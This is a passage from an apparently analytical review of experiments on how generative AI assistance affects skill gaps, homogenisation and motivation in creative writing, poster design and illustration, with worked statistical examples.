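An AI model can outscore people on the ten-word test without matching them in actual writing. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people. GPT-4, released in 2023, outscored the average person on the test, but its haikus and film synopses ranged less widely in meaning than those written by people.

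This also means online participants can raise their scores by asking a chatbot for the words. Experimenters might catch some who do this by looking for words that recur across lists. "Microscope" appeared in 70 per cent of GPT-4's lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of theirs.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) used the ten-word test to sort writers in a short-story experiment. Any gap found this way is between people who are good and bad at thinking of remote associations, and that ability is at most one part of writing skill.

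### General ability and domain expertise

General ability means the reasoning, knowledge and education that help across many tasks, while domain expertise comes from training and practice in one creative field. *Augmenting Minds or Automating Skills* (Huang, Jin and Li, 2024) examined both in two randomised experiments, one on flash fiction (very short stories) and one on composing songs. AI made general ability more valuable and domain expertise less so, which means the interaction effect was positive for general ability and negative for domain expertise. Huang and colleagues suggest that general ability helps people adapt to the tool and integrate its ideas. The experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so they tested much weaker AI than people use now.

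A made-up example shows how both results can come from the same experiment. Suppose it includes equal numbers of four kinds of writer, who get these average scores:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trained nor high in general ability | 40 | 60 |
| High in general ability only | 45 | 75 |
| Trained only | 65 | 65 |
| Trained and high in general ability | 70 | 80 |

Training adds 25 points to a writer's score without AI and 5 with it. High general ability adds 5 points without AI and 15 with it. A researcher who sorted the writers by training would report that AI narrowed the skill gap by 20 points, while one who sorted them by a reasoning test would report that AI widened it by 10. Sorting them by their scores on a story written without AI would show the narrowing but not the widening, because the trained writers would make up the upper half and everyone else the lower half.

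In real samples the two kinds of skill often go together, for instance because art schools select bright applicants. Researchers therefore need to measure both and put both interactions into the same regression:

score = a + b × AI + c₁ × expertise + c₂ × ability + d₁ × (AI × expertise) + d₂ × (AI × ability)

Here d₁ compares people with different expertise but the same general ability, and d₂ compares people with different general ability but the same expertise. In the example, d₁ is −20 and d₂ is 10.

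Even then, d₂ doesn't prove that reasoning ability itself makes AI more useful. Nobody can randomly assign intelligence or a university degree, and educated people may have had more practice with chatbots. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats skill at directing AI and checking its output as a separate kind of human capital. In its learning experiment, AI narrowed the gaps between students with different grades and prior knowledge but opened a gap between students who were good at interacting with it and students who were bad at it. Similarly, *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity* (Sun et al., 2025) reports a field experiment in which AI helped employees more if they had strong metacognitive strategies, meaning habits of planning and monitoring their own thinking.

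The finding that education becomes more valuable seems to contradict the Argentine experiment, in which AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. This may be because the Argentine task had a correct answer, which the assistant could supply, and education made a large difference to how well people did it without AI. A very short story has no correct answer, and a degree may not help people much when they write one without AI. The Spanish debating competition would also fit this explanation, since scholarship holders had almost no lead until they got ChatGPT. But three studies with different tasks, people and measures of skill can't establish it.

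### Skill that persists with AI

*Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity* presents two studies with 442 people in total. In the first, people wrote stories without AI and with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Those whose unaided stories were more original also tended to write better stories with AI (beta = 0.42). This beta means that people one standard deviation above average without AI would typically be 0.42 standard deviations above average with it.

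The second study tested whether broader abilities also predicted how well people created with AI. The researchers measured creative ability with idea-generation and story-writing tasks, and intelligence with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Both predicted performance on entirely different creative tasks done with AI (betas of 0.39 for creativity and 0.35 for intelligence). This is decent evidence that creative skill carries over from one task to another, contrary to the studies ASCD described. Creativity with AI was also statistically separable from creativity without it, so a test taken without AI cannot fully measure how creative people are with it.

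These results show that skill persists when people use AI. They don't show whether AI narrowed the gap, because everyone had access to it and there is no unaided slope for comparison. Noy and Zhang found a correlation of 0.41 between two writing tasks done without ChatGPT, but we can't use that figure to conclude that GPT-4o changed nothing, because two unaided stories might correlate much more or less strongly than two business documents.

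A beta of 0.42 is even compatible with a large narrowing. Suppose that unaided scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that two unaided stories by the same person correlate at 0.6. Writers who are 15 points apart on the first story would then be 9 points apart on the second, on average. If AI reduced the standard deviation of the second scores to 8 points, a beta of 0.42 would put the same writers only 3.4 points apart. AI would have cut the gap by more than 60 per cent, but readers could not tell this from the beta alone.

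Automated scoring could raise or lower such a beta. Programs that score originality by the distance between word meanings can give different scores because of differences that readers would barely notice. Olson and colleagues point out that "do a collage" gets a different score from a wordier description of the same use for a magazine. If software scored both of a person's stories, a habit of writing long sentences could affect both scores and raise the beta. If the AI wrote most of the second story, the habit might not show up there, and the beta would fall. Ratings by readers would show whether the people who do well with AI also write stories that others prefer.

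One paper found that AI made domain expertise less valuable, and the other found that unaided skill still mattered. These findings are compatible, because expertise can become less valuable and still help. In the table of four writers, for example, training still adds 5 points with AI. An unaided story also reflects general ability, so it could still predict AI-assisted work even if training no longer helped. Huang and colleagues offer the better evidence on whether AI changes the gap, because they ran randomised experiments.

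### How noise hides a change in the gap

A noisy baseline can shrink the measured interaction effect. Suppose AI narrows the true gap between two equally large groups of writers from 30 points to 20, but the researcher sorts them with a short test that puts one writer in five in the wrong group. The study would then tend to find that the gap narrowed by less than 10 points.

| | Without AI | With AI |
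|---|---|---|
| Truly less skilled | 40 | 55 |
| Truly skilled | 70 | 75 |
| **True gap** | **30** | **20** |
| Sorted as less skilled | 46 | 59 |
| Sorted as skilled | 64 | 71 |
| **Measured gap** | **18** | **12** |

Four fifths of the group sorted as less skilled really are less skilled and one fifth are skilled, so the group's unaided average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46. The measured interaction effect is −6 points instead of −10. Statisticians call this attenuation. The researcher would need nearly three times as many people to detect the smaller effect, and without them might wrongly conclude that AI helps everyone equally.

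When skill is a score instead of a label, the estimated slopes are the true slopes multiplied by the measure's reliability (repeatability). In *Experiencing more meaningful coincidences is associated with more real-life creativity*, researchers asked people for creative uses of a brick and a paperclip. The number of ideas had a reliability of 0.86, but the software's originality scores had a reliability of only 0.56. If each extra point of true skill added 0.50 points to a story without AI and 0.25 with it, a baseline measure with a reliability of 0.56 would give slopes of 0.28 and 0.14, shrinking the interaction from −0.25 to −0.14.

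Olson and colleagues seem to have run into the same problem. In their student samples, participants listed as many uses as they could for five objects, and originality correlated at 0.32 with the ten-word test. In a later sample, participants gave just one use for each of two objects, and the correlation was 0.13. They think the shorter task was less precise. The later participants were also much older on average and came from 98 countries, so imprecision may not fully explain the lower correlation.

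Averaging several unaided pieces gives a more reliable measure of skill. If scores on two stories by the same writer correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.5 for a single story, 0.67 for the average of two and 0.75 for the average of three. This works only if the luck differs from story to story, and three stories written on the same bad day will share some of it.

Noise causes a subtler problem when researchers compare two kinds of skill. If they measure general ability with a good test and expertise with one vague question, some of the effect of expertise will look like an effect of general ability. Where experts also tend to have higher general ability, this makes the two estimated interactions more similar. In such a sample, this error alone could not create the opposite signs that Huang and colleagues found.

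### The people who are missing

An experiment can measure skill gaps only among the people who take part. Suppose an assistant guarantees everyone a score of at least 60, as in one of the three simple rules above. Two students who would have scored 40 and 50 now both score 60, so a study that recruited only students would find that AI had eliminated the skill gap. A professional who scores 80 unaided gains nothing from the assistant but remains 20 points ahead of both students. The study would not measure this gap between beginners and professionals, which is the one an editor or an art student would care about.

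*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026) studied only non-expert writers, though their experience varied, and lists the lack of experts as a limitation. It also cites earlier evidence that raters find stories by experts more creative than stories by AI. An AI draft that improves a non-expert's story might therefore make an expert's story worse, and data from non-experts alone would not show this.

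A narrow sample also makes skill harder to measure. Suppose luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to everyone's baseline score. In a mixed group of beginners and professionals whose true skill has a standard deviation of 15, the reliability is 15² / (15² + 10²), or 0.69. Among students on one course, where that standard deviation is only 6, it is 6² / (6² + 10²), or 0.26. A test that worked well in the mixed group would then be a poor guide to which students were more skilled, and the estimated interaction would shrink to about a quarter of its real size.

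Recruiting both beginners and professionals solves these problems but brings back the difficulty with occupations, since the two groups will differ in more than skill. Researchers can reduce this difficulty by first giving everyone the same task to do without AI. They can then check whether people with higher baseline scores gain more or less from AI within each group, as well as between the two groups.

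## When the AI supplies ideas

A story can fail because the writer had no good idea or couldn't carry one out. Some AI assistants help only with the first problem, by suggesting a plot and leaving the writing to the user. If weaker writers fall short mainly because they lack ideas, they should gain most from this kind of help.

Suppose readers score story ideas out of 10, ignoring how well the stories are written. A less skilled writer's own idea gets 3, a skilled writer's gets 8 and the AI's gets 6. If each writer uses the better of their own idea and the AI's, the gap falls from 5 points to 2. But reading a suggestion can make it hard to think of anything else, which psychologists call anchoring. If the AI's idea keeps the skilled writer from getting above 7, the gap falls to 1, partly because the skilled writer's idea is worse than it would have been without the AI.

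Getting several suggestions can help a user more than getting one, as long as the user can spot the best. If the quality of AI ideas has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five unrelated ideas will on average be 1.16 points better than a single idea. Five versions of the same plot would not provide this benefit.

### Short stories with plots from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They recruited 293 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After the ten-word creativity test, each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet. The researchers randomly assigned 95 writers to work without AI, 100 to a group that could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and 98 to a group that could ask for up to five. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest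 model at the time and has long been surpassed.

Each idea was a three-sentence plot summary. The writers couldn't change the prompt or discuss the result with GPT-4, and the website stopped them from copying and pasting the text. Of the writers offered one idea, 82 per cent asked for it. Of those offered up to five, 95 per cent asked for at least one and about a quarter took all five.

Another 600 people from Prolific, chosen as ordinary readers rather than publishing experts, each read six stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. Most stories had between 11 and 13 readers. They rated each story on nine-point scales for novelty (how novel, original and rare it was) and usefulness, which combined how well it suited its audience, whether it could become a book and how likely a publisher was to develop it.

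| Average rating | No AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.85 | 4.06 (+5.4%) | 4.16 (+8.1%) |
| Usefulness | 5.02 | 5.21 (+3.7%) | 5.48 (+9.0%) |

Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written, more enjoyable and more surprising, though no funnier. But writers who had AI ideas rated their own stories about the same as writers who had none.

### Did AI make the writers equal?

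Low scorers on the ten-word test gained the most. With access to up to five AI ideas, their stories were rated 10.7 per cent more novel and 11.5 per cent more useful than those of low scorers without AI, while high scorers' ratings hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser conclude that access to five ideas "effectively equalizes the creativity scores" of more and less creative writers.

The slopes in Doshi and Hauser's supplement express this in rating points. Each figure below is the expected difference in rating between two writers one standard deviation apart on the ten-word test.

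| | No AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Usefulness | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

One idea did not narrow the gap in novelty. Five ideas seem to have closed about three quarters of the novelty gap and all of the usefulness gap. But the novelty estimate is imprecise. The interaction effect was −0.028 rating points for each point on the ten-word test, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.052 to −0.004. The slope without AI was 0.038, so the true narrowing could be anything from about an eighth of the gap to all of it.

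Even this interval is probably too narrow. Doshi and Hauser's margins of error account for each reader rating several stories, but not for each story being rated by about twelve readers. If a low scorer with AI wrote an unusually good story, all twelve ratings would be high, and treating them as separate evidence about AI would exaggerate how much we know. If 15 per cent of the variation in ratings came from differences between stories, the margins of error should be about √(1 + 11 × 0.15), or 1.6, times as wide. The narrowing in usefulness would then be only just statistically significant, and the narrowing in novelty would not be significant. The average gains from five ideas would also remain significant. Doshi and Hauser have published their data and code, so anyone can replace this rough correction with an exact one.

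The well-known skill analysis was also only a secondary analysis in the study's preregistration, a public plan for the study. Doshi and Hauser planned to check whether the effects differed by several traits, including creativity test scores, self-rated creativity, experience with AI, gender, education and income. They didn't predict who would gain more. They clearly didn't invent the comparison after seeing the results, but with so many traits, one might show a pattern by chance.

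The top of the rating scale is unlikely to explain why high scorers gained so little. Average ratings without AI were far below the maximum of 9, and even the best stories averaged 6.6 for novelty and 7.6 for usefulness. The eight-sentence limit may have limited their gains, because it left little room for character or style. A strong writer might get more out of a good plot in a longer story.

Noise in the ten-word test can't explain the narrowing either, because noise would tend to hide a narrowing. But the test rewards remote associations, which are close to what GPT-4 was supplying. If Doshi and Hauser had sorted the writers by prose quality, they might have found that stronger writers made better use of the same plots.

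The gap that AI closed was also small. Without AI, writers one standard deviation above and below the average on the ten-word test would differ by about half a point in novelty. The most and least novel stories written without AI averaged 6.1 and 1.5. In the five-idea group they averaged 6.6 and 1.9, so the extremes were about as far apart. GPT-4's ideas weakened the link between the word test and the ratings, but the writers' ratings still varied widely.

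### Better stories, but more alike

When many people use the same AI, their work can become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Doshi and Hauser measured it by scoring how similar each story was to the average of all the other stories in its group, with identical texts scoring 100. Their method resembles the ten-word test, but it compares whole texts rather than words and scores similarity rather than distance.

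Stories written without AI had an average similarity of 90.0. One AI idea raised this by 0.87 points, and up to five ideas raised it by 0.72. Scores without AI covered a range of 8.1 points, and Doshi and Hauser express the increases as 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. Similarity itself rose by only about 1 per cent, but *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) repeats the larger percentages as if they were increases in similarity itself. The effect is moderate, at roughly half a standard deviation of the scores without AI.

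The stories converged partly because writers stayed close to the plots they were given. Stories in the AI groups were about four points more similar to an AI idea than stories written without AI were to a random AI idea on the same topic. The plots were also very similar to each other. When Wan and Kalman sent GPT-4 the request about a different planet 30 times, the average similarity between two plots was 91.

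*Echoes in AI* (2025) describes the same tendency in a test that gave GPT-4 the opening of a short story by Franz Kafka. GPT-4's endings were conventional and much alike, while Kafka's was unusual. The paper also cites an experiment in which each person's ideas were as varied with AI as without it, but ideas across the whole group were less varied. People looking only at their own ideas would therefore have had no reason to suspect a problem.

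A skill gap can close while the stories as a whole become less varied. For example, ten writers might each write a story with a different plot, with the five skilled writers scoring 70 and the other five scoring 40. If an AI then gives the five less skilled writers the same clever plot and their stories also score 70, the gap disappears, but the ten stories now contain only six plots.

Someone who reads just one of the stories can't notice this, and Doshi and Hauser's readers had little chance to, because they saw only two stories on each topic. Their ratings show how unusual a story seemed compared with whatever they had read before, but are a poor guide to how it would fare among three hundred entries. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers end up with less variety.

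### More varied suggestions

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories converged because Doshi and Hauser had used the same GPT-4 prompt for everyone writing on a given topic. They used OpenAI's o1-preview to invent ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, ways of thinking and tastes in books, and then asked GPT-4o for 30 plots that each persona would write. The most distinctive persona was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loved comedy and had a plot in which the characters must learn an alien language through balloon animals.

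Pairs of plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 87.4 for pairs from the same persona and 91 for pairs from the plain request. However, the persona plots came from a newer model, which may account for some of the difference from the plain request.

Wan and Kalman then repeated the writing experiment and analysed 97 stories. The average similarity of a story to its group was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with access to one persona plot and 90.2 with access to up to five. These differences could easily be due to chance. Wan and Kalman calculated that the experiment had only a 55 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size they observed.

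Even so, the persona plots probably didn't make the stories more alike by as much as Doshi and Hauser found. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of one plot runs from about −1.4 to 0.5 points, which excludes their increase of 0.87. The interval for up to five plots only just excludes their increase of 0.72.

Wan and Kalman also report some evidence that one persona plot made stories more varied than no AI. In an analysis that compared every pair of stories, similarity was 1.07 points lower with one plot (p = 0.019). But a more cautious analysis, which used one average per story, gave a p-value of 0.064, so I would not put much weight on the extra variety.

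No group in the experiment received plots from the plain request, so the newer model could explain part of the contrast with Doshi and Hauser's result. Wan and Kalman also analysed only the stories' variety and vocabulary and did not measure how good readers thought they were. A plot about balloon animals may be harder for a weak writer to use than a standard treasure hunt, in which case more varied ideas would do less to close the skill gap.

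AI ideas can also add variety without improving quality. In a large online experiment, people saw example ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before thinking of their own. Seeing many AI examples made the ideas more varied across the group but no more creative individually. The comparison group saw examples from other people, so the result suggests that ChatGPT's examples were no more helpful than human ones. It doesn't conflict with Doshi and Hauser's finding that an AI idea is better than no help.

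How much of the thinking people do themselves may also matter. Hosanagar and Ahn used GPT-4o to sort the stories from their experiment into nine genres. Where people still helped to find the idea and outline the plot, the stories were not significantly more similar in their mix of genres than stories written without AI. Where people left more of the creative work to ChatGPT, individual stories combined more genres and drew less on personal experience. Stories averaged 4.07 genres in the group that left most to ChatGPT, compared with 3.45 in the group that wrote without it. Genre is a crude measure of similarity, though, because two stories that each combine four of the nine genres tend to overlap more than two that each combine three, even if their plots have nothing in common.

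### Ideas or wording?

An AI that suggests a plot also supplies words, and a writer may benefit from either. Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, tried to separate the two. They asked 360 people at a laboratory in Venice, mostly economics students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could create things with their thoughts. Of these, 212 were randomly chosen to have access to an assistant that the paper calls ChatGPT-4.2, and they could ask it anything. Four Italian speakers, who did not know about the AI, rated each text from 1 to 10.

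Access to the assistant raised the average rating by about 0.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. Of the students with access, 43 per cent asked it for an idea at least once. Atzori and colleagues also measured how many distinctive words each final text shared with the AI's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Students who asked for ideas scored 0.303 higher on this scale, and each full point on it went with a rating 0.848 points higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the benefit that ran through shared wording:

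0.303 × 0.848 = 0.257

Asking for an idea was associated with a total gain of 0.444 points. Shared wording accounts for 0.256 points of that, a little under 60 per cent, and the remaining 0.188 points is the direct effect of asking. Atzori and colleagues call the direct effect negligible, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.65, so it could be zero or larger than the effect through shared wording.

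The students also chose whether to ask for ideas and how much of the AI's text to use. Those who asked for ideas and used more of the text may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their ratings. Sharing words with the AI's text doesn't necessarily mean a student copied its prose. A student who takes up the AI's idea of a library that stores dreams will write "library" and "dreams" even if they write every sentence themselves, so some of the benefit of the idea will count as a benefit of wording.

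Doshi and Hauser's experiment offers some evidence that the AI's ideas help even without its wording, because writers gained even though they couldn't paste its text. They could still retype it, and some may have. One story from the one-idea group opens with "a mighty crew" that "embarks on a thrilling adventure", which sounds more like GPT-4 than like most other entries. A cleaner test would give all writers the same idea, randomly assigning them to see it in a few words or in polished sentences.

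Atzori and colleagues also gave their students the ten-word test. Scores predicted ratings among students without AI but not among those with it, which they take as a sign that AI partly makes up for differences in creative ability. But they ran a separate regression for each group and did not test whether the results differed. The estimate for students with AI is so imprecise that its margin of error includes the estimate for those without it. Even without AI, higher test scores went with better ratings only up to a point, so it isn't clear there was a simple gap to close.

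Students who had more books at home used the assistant less and copied less of its wording. If those students are also the better writers, AI could narrow the gap simply because they use it less.

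## When the AI carries out the work

Many AI assistants not only suggest ideas but also draft the text or draw the picture, so the user's own technique matters less. Technique takes years to learn and is much of what separates professionals from beginners, so this kind of help could narrow the skill gap a lot.

How far the gap narrows depends on how skilled people use the tool. Suppose an illustration can earn up to 50 points for its idea and 50 for its drawing. A beginner gets 25 and 15, a total of 40, and a professional gets 30 and 45, a total of 75. An image generator whose drawing scores 35 raises the beginner's total to 60. If the professional keeps drawing by hand, the gap falls from 35 points to 15. But the generator takes minutes and drawing takes hours, so the professional may accept the generator's picture and score 65. The gap then falls to 5, partly because her work has got worse.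 If she instead tries to bring the generator's picture up to her own standard, she may spend longer on it than drawing from scratch would have taken.

Skilled people may also get better pictures from the generator. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025), professional artists and laypeople used the same tool, and the artists made more accurate copies and came up with more varied ideas.

### Posters designed in two stages

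In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou, Wang and colleagues separated AI's effect on ideas from its effect on execution by giving people AI for one, the other, both or neither. In their first experiment, 192 students each designed a poster to promote a small rural county in south-east China. The 84 who were studying design counted as experts, and the others studied subjects such as marketing. The students spent about ten minutes brainstorming and sketching, then about 27 minutes turning their favourite idea into a finished poster.

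The researchers randomly assigned which stages, if any, included access to Stable Diffusion V1.1, an early image generator that is now long out of date. Three design professionals scored the sketches and finished posters from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance (how well the design suited its purpose) and complexity. For the implementation stage, the researchers analysed how much each score rose between the sketch and the finished poster.

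The table compares students who had AI in only one stage with students who never had it. Standard errors for the interaction effects (design students minus novices) are in brackets.

| | Idea stage: effect on novices | Idea stage: interaction effect | Implementation: effect on novices | Implementation: interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.33 | −0.03 (0.28) | 0.62 | −0.38 (0.41) |
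| Relevance | 0.42 | −0.37 (0.26) | 0.52 | −0.43 (0.37) |
| Complexity | 1.42 | 0.04 (0.27) | 1.01 | −0.80 (0.38) |
| Extra minutes | 6.7 | 2.1 (2.4) | 1.0 | 12.2 (6.2) |

In the idea stage, AI helped both groups, and none of the interaction effects differs significantly from zero. That doesn't show that it helped them equally, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interaction effect on novelty runs from about −0.58 to 0.51. The design students might have gained much less than the novices or much more. Scores were also close to the bottom of the scale (novelty averaged 1.74, even including the designs made with AI), so novices' unaided sketches could not score much lower than design students'.

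The raters also compared rough sketches with AI-rendered images, so some of the gain in this stage may come from polish rather than ideas. Complexity rose by 97 per cent and relevance by only 24 per cent, which fits that explanation.

In the implementation stage, AI improved the novices' posters on all three measures without slowing them down. The design students' gains were small (0.24 points for novelty, 0.09 for relevance and 0.21 for complexity) and not statistically significant. Design students using AI also took 57 per cent longer than those without it. Hou and colleagues conclude that AI helps novices with implementation but not experts. But the difference between the groups is significant only for complexity and time, and the estimate for time is right on the 5 per cent threshold.

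A client would care most about the finished poster. Adding the estimates for the two stages gives a rough interaction effect for the finished work. For novelty, the sum is −0.70 with AI in the idea stage, −0.54 with AI in the implementation stage and −0.84 with AI in both. The sums for relevance and complexity are also negative, so the gap seems to have narrowed whether the students used AI in one stage or both.

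However, all nine sums rely on the same control group, which contained only about 20 design students. If those students happened to be unusually good, every sum would be too negative. The idea-stage results give some sign of this. Students who got AI only for implementation worked without it in the idea stage, just like the control group, so any difference between the two groups at that stage can only be chance. Yet comparing them gives an "interaction effect" of −0.16 for novelty and −0.30 for relevance, and the second figure is almost as large as the −0.37 in the table.

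For the second experiment, Hou and colleagues recruited 120 working designers and gave them Midjourney V6.1, a much better image generator from 2024. The designers made advertisements for a farm product from a poor rural area, as part of a real competition. Using AI in the idea stage raised novelty by 2.7 points. Designers who had sketched without AI closed about 1.1 points of that gap during implementation, as would be expected if some of the early lead came from polish.

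Professionals who used AI only for implementation took 14.6 minutes longer, and their novelty scores did not improve significantly more than the control group's. But their estimated gain was 0.60 points (confidence interval about −0.14 to 1.34), almost the same as the novices' 0.62 in the first experiment. The two experiments used different raters and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the result doesn't show that professionals gain nothing. This experiment also had no novices, so it can't show whether the better generator narrowed the gap.

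*Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) weakly supports the idea that novices gain more. Architecture students with less initial competence seemed to benefit when AI turned their early ideas into pictures. But the subgroup comparison was exploratory, and the students with and without AI also differed in how they worked and where their material came from.

### Why the experts were slower

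Hou and colleagues attribute the lost time to expertise fixation, also called the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a practised method even when a better one is available. In the standard example, a chess player can win from some positions with either a well-known five-step sequence or a less familiar three-step one, and most experts choose the longer one. By the same logic, designers who have learned to build up a poster from a sketch would struggle to incorporate a picture generated all at once.

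Screen recordings partly support this account. Professionals who used AI for implementation made an average of 16.3 revisions, compared with 13.0 in the control group (p = 0.02). Among design students, the averages were 17.5 and 12.2, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Professionals also reported that using AI for implementation changed their usual routine, while using it for ideas did not.

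Hou and colleagues found little evidence for the rival explanation that AI gave designers too many options. Professionals with AI tried about twice as many ideas as those without it, but almost everyone took a single idea into the next stage, and professionals with AI felt no more overloaded. The researchers also found that AI hadn't changed the students' confidence.

Trained designers may instead have made more revisions because they noticed more faults in the AI picture and took the time to fix them. The tool may also have been awkward to use, because image generators of this kind return a flat picture instead of separate layers that a designer can adjust. Either way, extra editing would be a sensible response to an unsatisfactory picture. In the chess experiments, researchers knew that the experts had missed a better solution, but nobody has shown that these designers overlooked a better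 way of using the generator.

If experts lost time because the tool was awkward, they should lose less with AI that works inside their usual software. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool on 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but do not usually design them. A random half of each group got Figma Make, which turns typed requests into working prototypes. Participants changed a social media app to match a picture of the target design, and those with Figma Make could edit its version by hand. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool.

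The designers did not lose time overall. On the hardest task, adding a pop-up panel for comments, they finished almost eight minutes sooner with the tool. The product managers gained far more. They took 26.5 minutes longer than the designers over the three tasks without the tool, but only about 7.6 minutes longer with it. The gap may have narrowed even more than this, because Stewart and colleagues timed only completed tasks. Many product managers without the tool never finished the hardest task, and those who didn't finish were probably the slower ones.

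This trial shows that experts don't have to lose time when AI carries out the work. But matching a picture takes no creativity, and the participants did not have to decide whether the AI's design was good enough. The trial also doesn't show whether the designers in the earlier experiments were attached to their methods or had an awkward tool.

Fitting AI into an expert's usual way of working may not make the work feel easier. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), six intermediate users and six professionals edited images with controls that AI made for them. Only the intermediate users found this less mentally demanding than editing without those controls. However, the professionals already found the editing fairly easy, so they had little to gain, and twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion.

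### A good picture in fifteen minutes

A good AI picture may also tempt experts to stop early. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied this with 219 professional and student artists in August and September 2024. The artists were 23 on average, and about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design. Each made two illustrations of passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes per illustration. Everyone made the first without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, a Chinese image generator that the researchers compare to Midjourney and DALL-E, while the other 51 again worked without AI. The best illustrations won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

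The artists recorded themselves at work, and 146 recordings were usable. The researchers took a snapshot from these every 15 minutes. Experts who didn't know which artists had used AI scored the snapshots and the finished illustrations from 0 to 100. No expert saw two images of the same illustration in progress. Plotting the average scores against time gives a quality curve, which shows how good the work was at each point and how fast it was improving.

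With AI, the average illustration reached 53 points within 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. By the 60-minute mark, further improvement in the AI-assisted work was indistinguishable from zero, while unaided work kept improving until about the 120-minute mark. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, AI no longer made a significant difference to quality.

Access to AI cut the average time artists spent by 24 minutes. Most artists without AI worked until the time limit, while many with it stopped after about an hour, when their work had stopped improving. Jie Gong, one of the researchers, says in HKU Bulletin's *Artists' Dilemma* (2026) that AI "encourages people to settle for 'good enough'".

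Chen and colleagues call this a loss of motivation, meaning that extra work brought the artists less reward, not that they cared less about quality. An artist whose work had improved by 10 points less in the previous 15 minutes was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop, with or without AI. The researchers conclude that AI did not change how willing the artists were to spend time improving quality.

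The regressions leave some room for doubt. When an illustration had stopped improving, the average artist had a 17 per cent chance of stopping work within the next 15 minutes if AI was available, compared with 10 per cent on the first illustration. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, artists with AI stopped sooner even at the same rate of progress, perhaps because the picture already looked finished.

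*Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes research with more than 3,500 people. Using AI improved their performance, but they were less motivated and more bored when they moved on to tasks without it. In experiments where people work with AI first and without it second, this boredom could lower their unaided scores.

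The illustrators had only one picture to make, so they could not use the time they saved to make another. A working illustrator could, but people who save time don't always produce more. In a survey for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the working time that people said AI saved them had almost no correlation (0.008) with the change in how much they produced.

### Did AI make some illustrations worse?

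Quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations on average, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.25). About 64 per cent of artists with access to AI scored higher on their second illustration than on their first, and the other 36 per cent scored lower. Chen and colleagues argue that lower motivation harmed the work of these 36 per cent more than AI directly helped it. They point out that most of this group (30 per cent of everyone with access to AI) also spent less time on the second illustration.

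But the 36 per cent doesn't show how many artists AI harmed, because two illustrations by the same artist can differ a lot in quality. If AI had no effect, about half the artists would score lower the second time by chance. Many would still score lower even if AI helped everyone equally. For example, if the two scores had a correlation of 0.13, as they did among AI users, and AI improved everyone's work by 0.47 standard deviations, about 36 per cent of artists would still do worse on the second illustration.

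Stopping early doesn't explain the lower scores very well either, because most artists spent less time on the second illustration whether their scores fell (30 of 36, or 83 per cent) or rose (47 of 64, or 73 per cent). A difference of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance in a sample this size. The changes in time and quality together differed significantly from those in the control group (p = 0.005), but a reduction in time alone could produce that result.

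When artists used AI, the time they spent also had almost no correlation with the quality of the finished illustration. Stopping after an hour therefore seems to have reduced quality very little, but we can't be sure, because the artists who stopped early may have been those whose pictures were going well.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a flatter quality curve is mathematically inevitable, because a faster start must leave less improvement for later if excellent work takes as long as ever. That is true under this condition, but a better image generator might also shorten the time excellent work takes. The experiment shows what artists did with a 2024 tool that gave them a quick start and little help after that.

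### Did the gap between illustrators narrow?

When Chen and colleagues divided the artists into quarters by their first illustration, the lowest quarter gained most from AI, but the differences between quarters were not statistically significant. With 51 people in the control group, each quarter had only about 13 artists working without AI both times, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. All four quarters cut their time by similar amounts, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from better artists stopping earlier.

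The researchers also examined whether artists who scored well on one illustration scored well on the other. The correlation between the two scores was 0.43 in the control group. Among artists who used AI, it was 0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that drawing technique matters less when AI does much of the drawing.

To find out whether 0.43 and 0.13 differ by more than chance, we can use Fisher's transformation, which converts each correlation into a number (its inverse hyperbolic tangent) with a roughly bell-shaped margin of error. The control group had 51 people. About 79 per cent of the 168 artists with access used AI, or about 133 people. The test statistic is:

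z = (0.460 − 0.131) / √(1 / (51 − 3) + 1 / (133 − 3)) = 1.95

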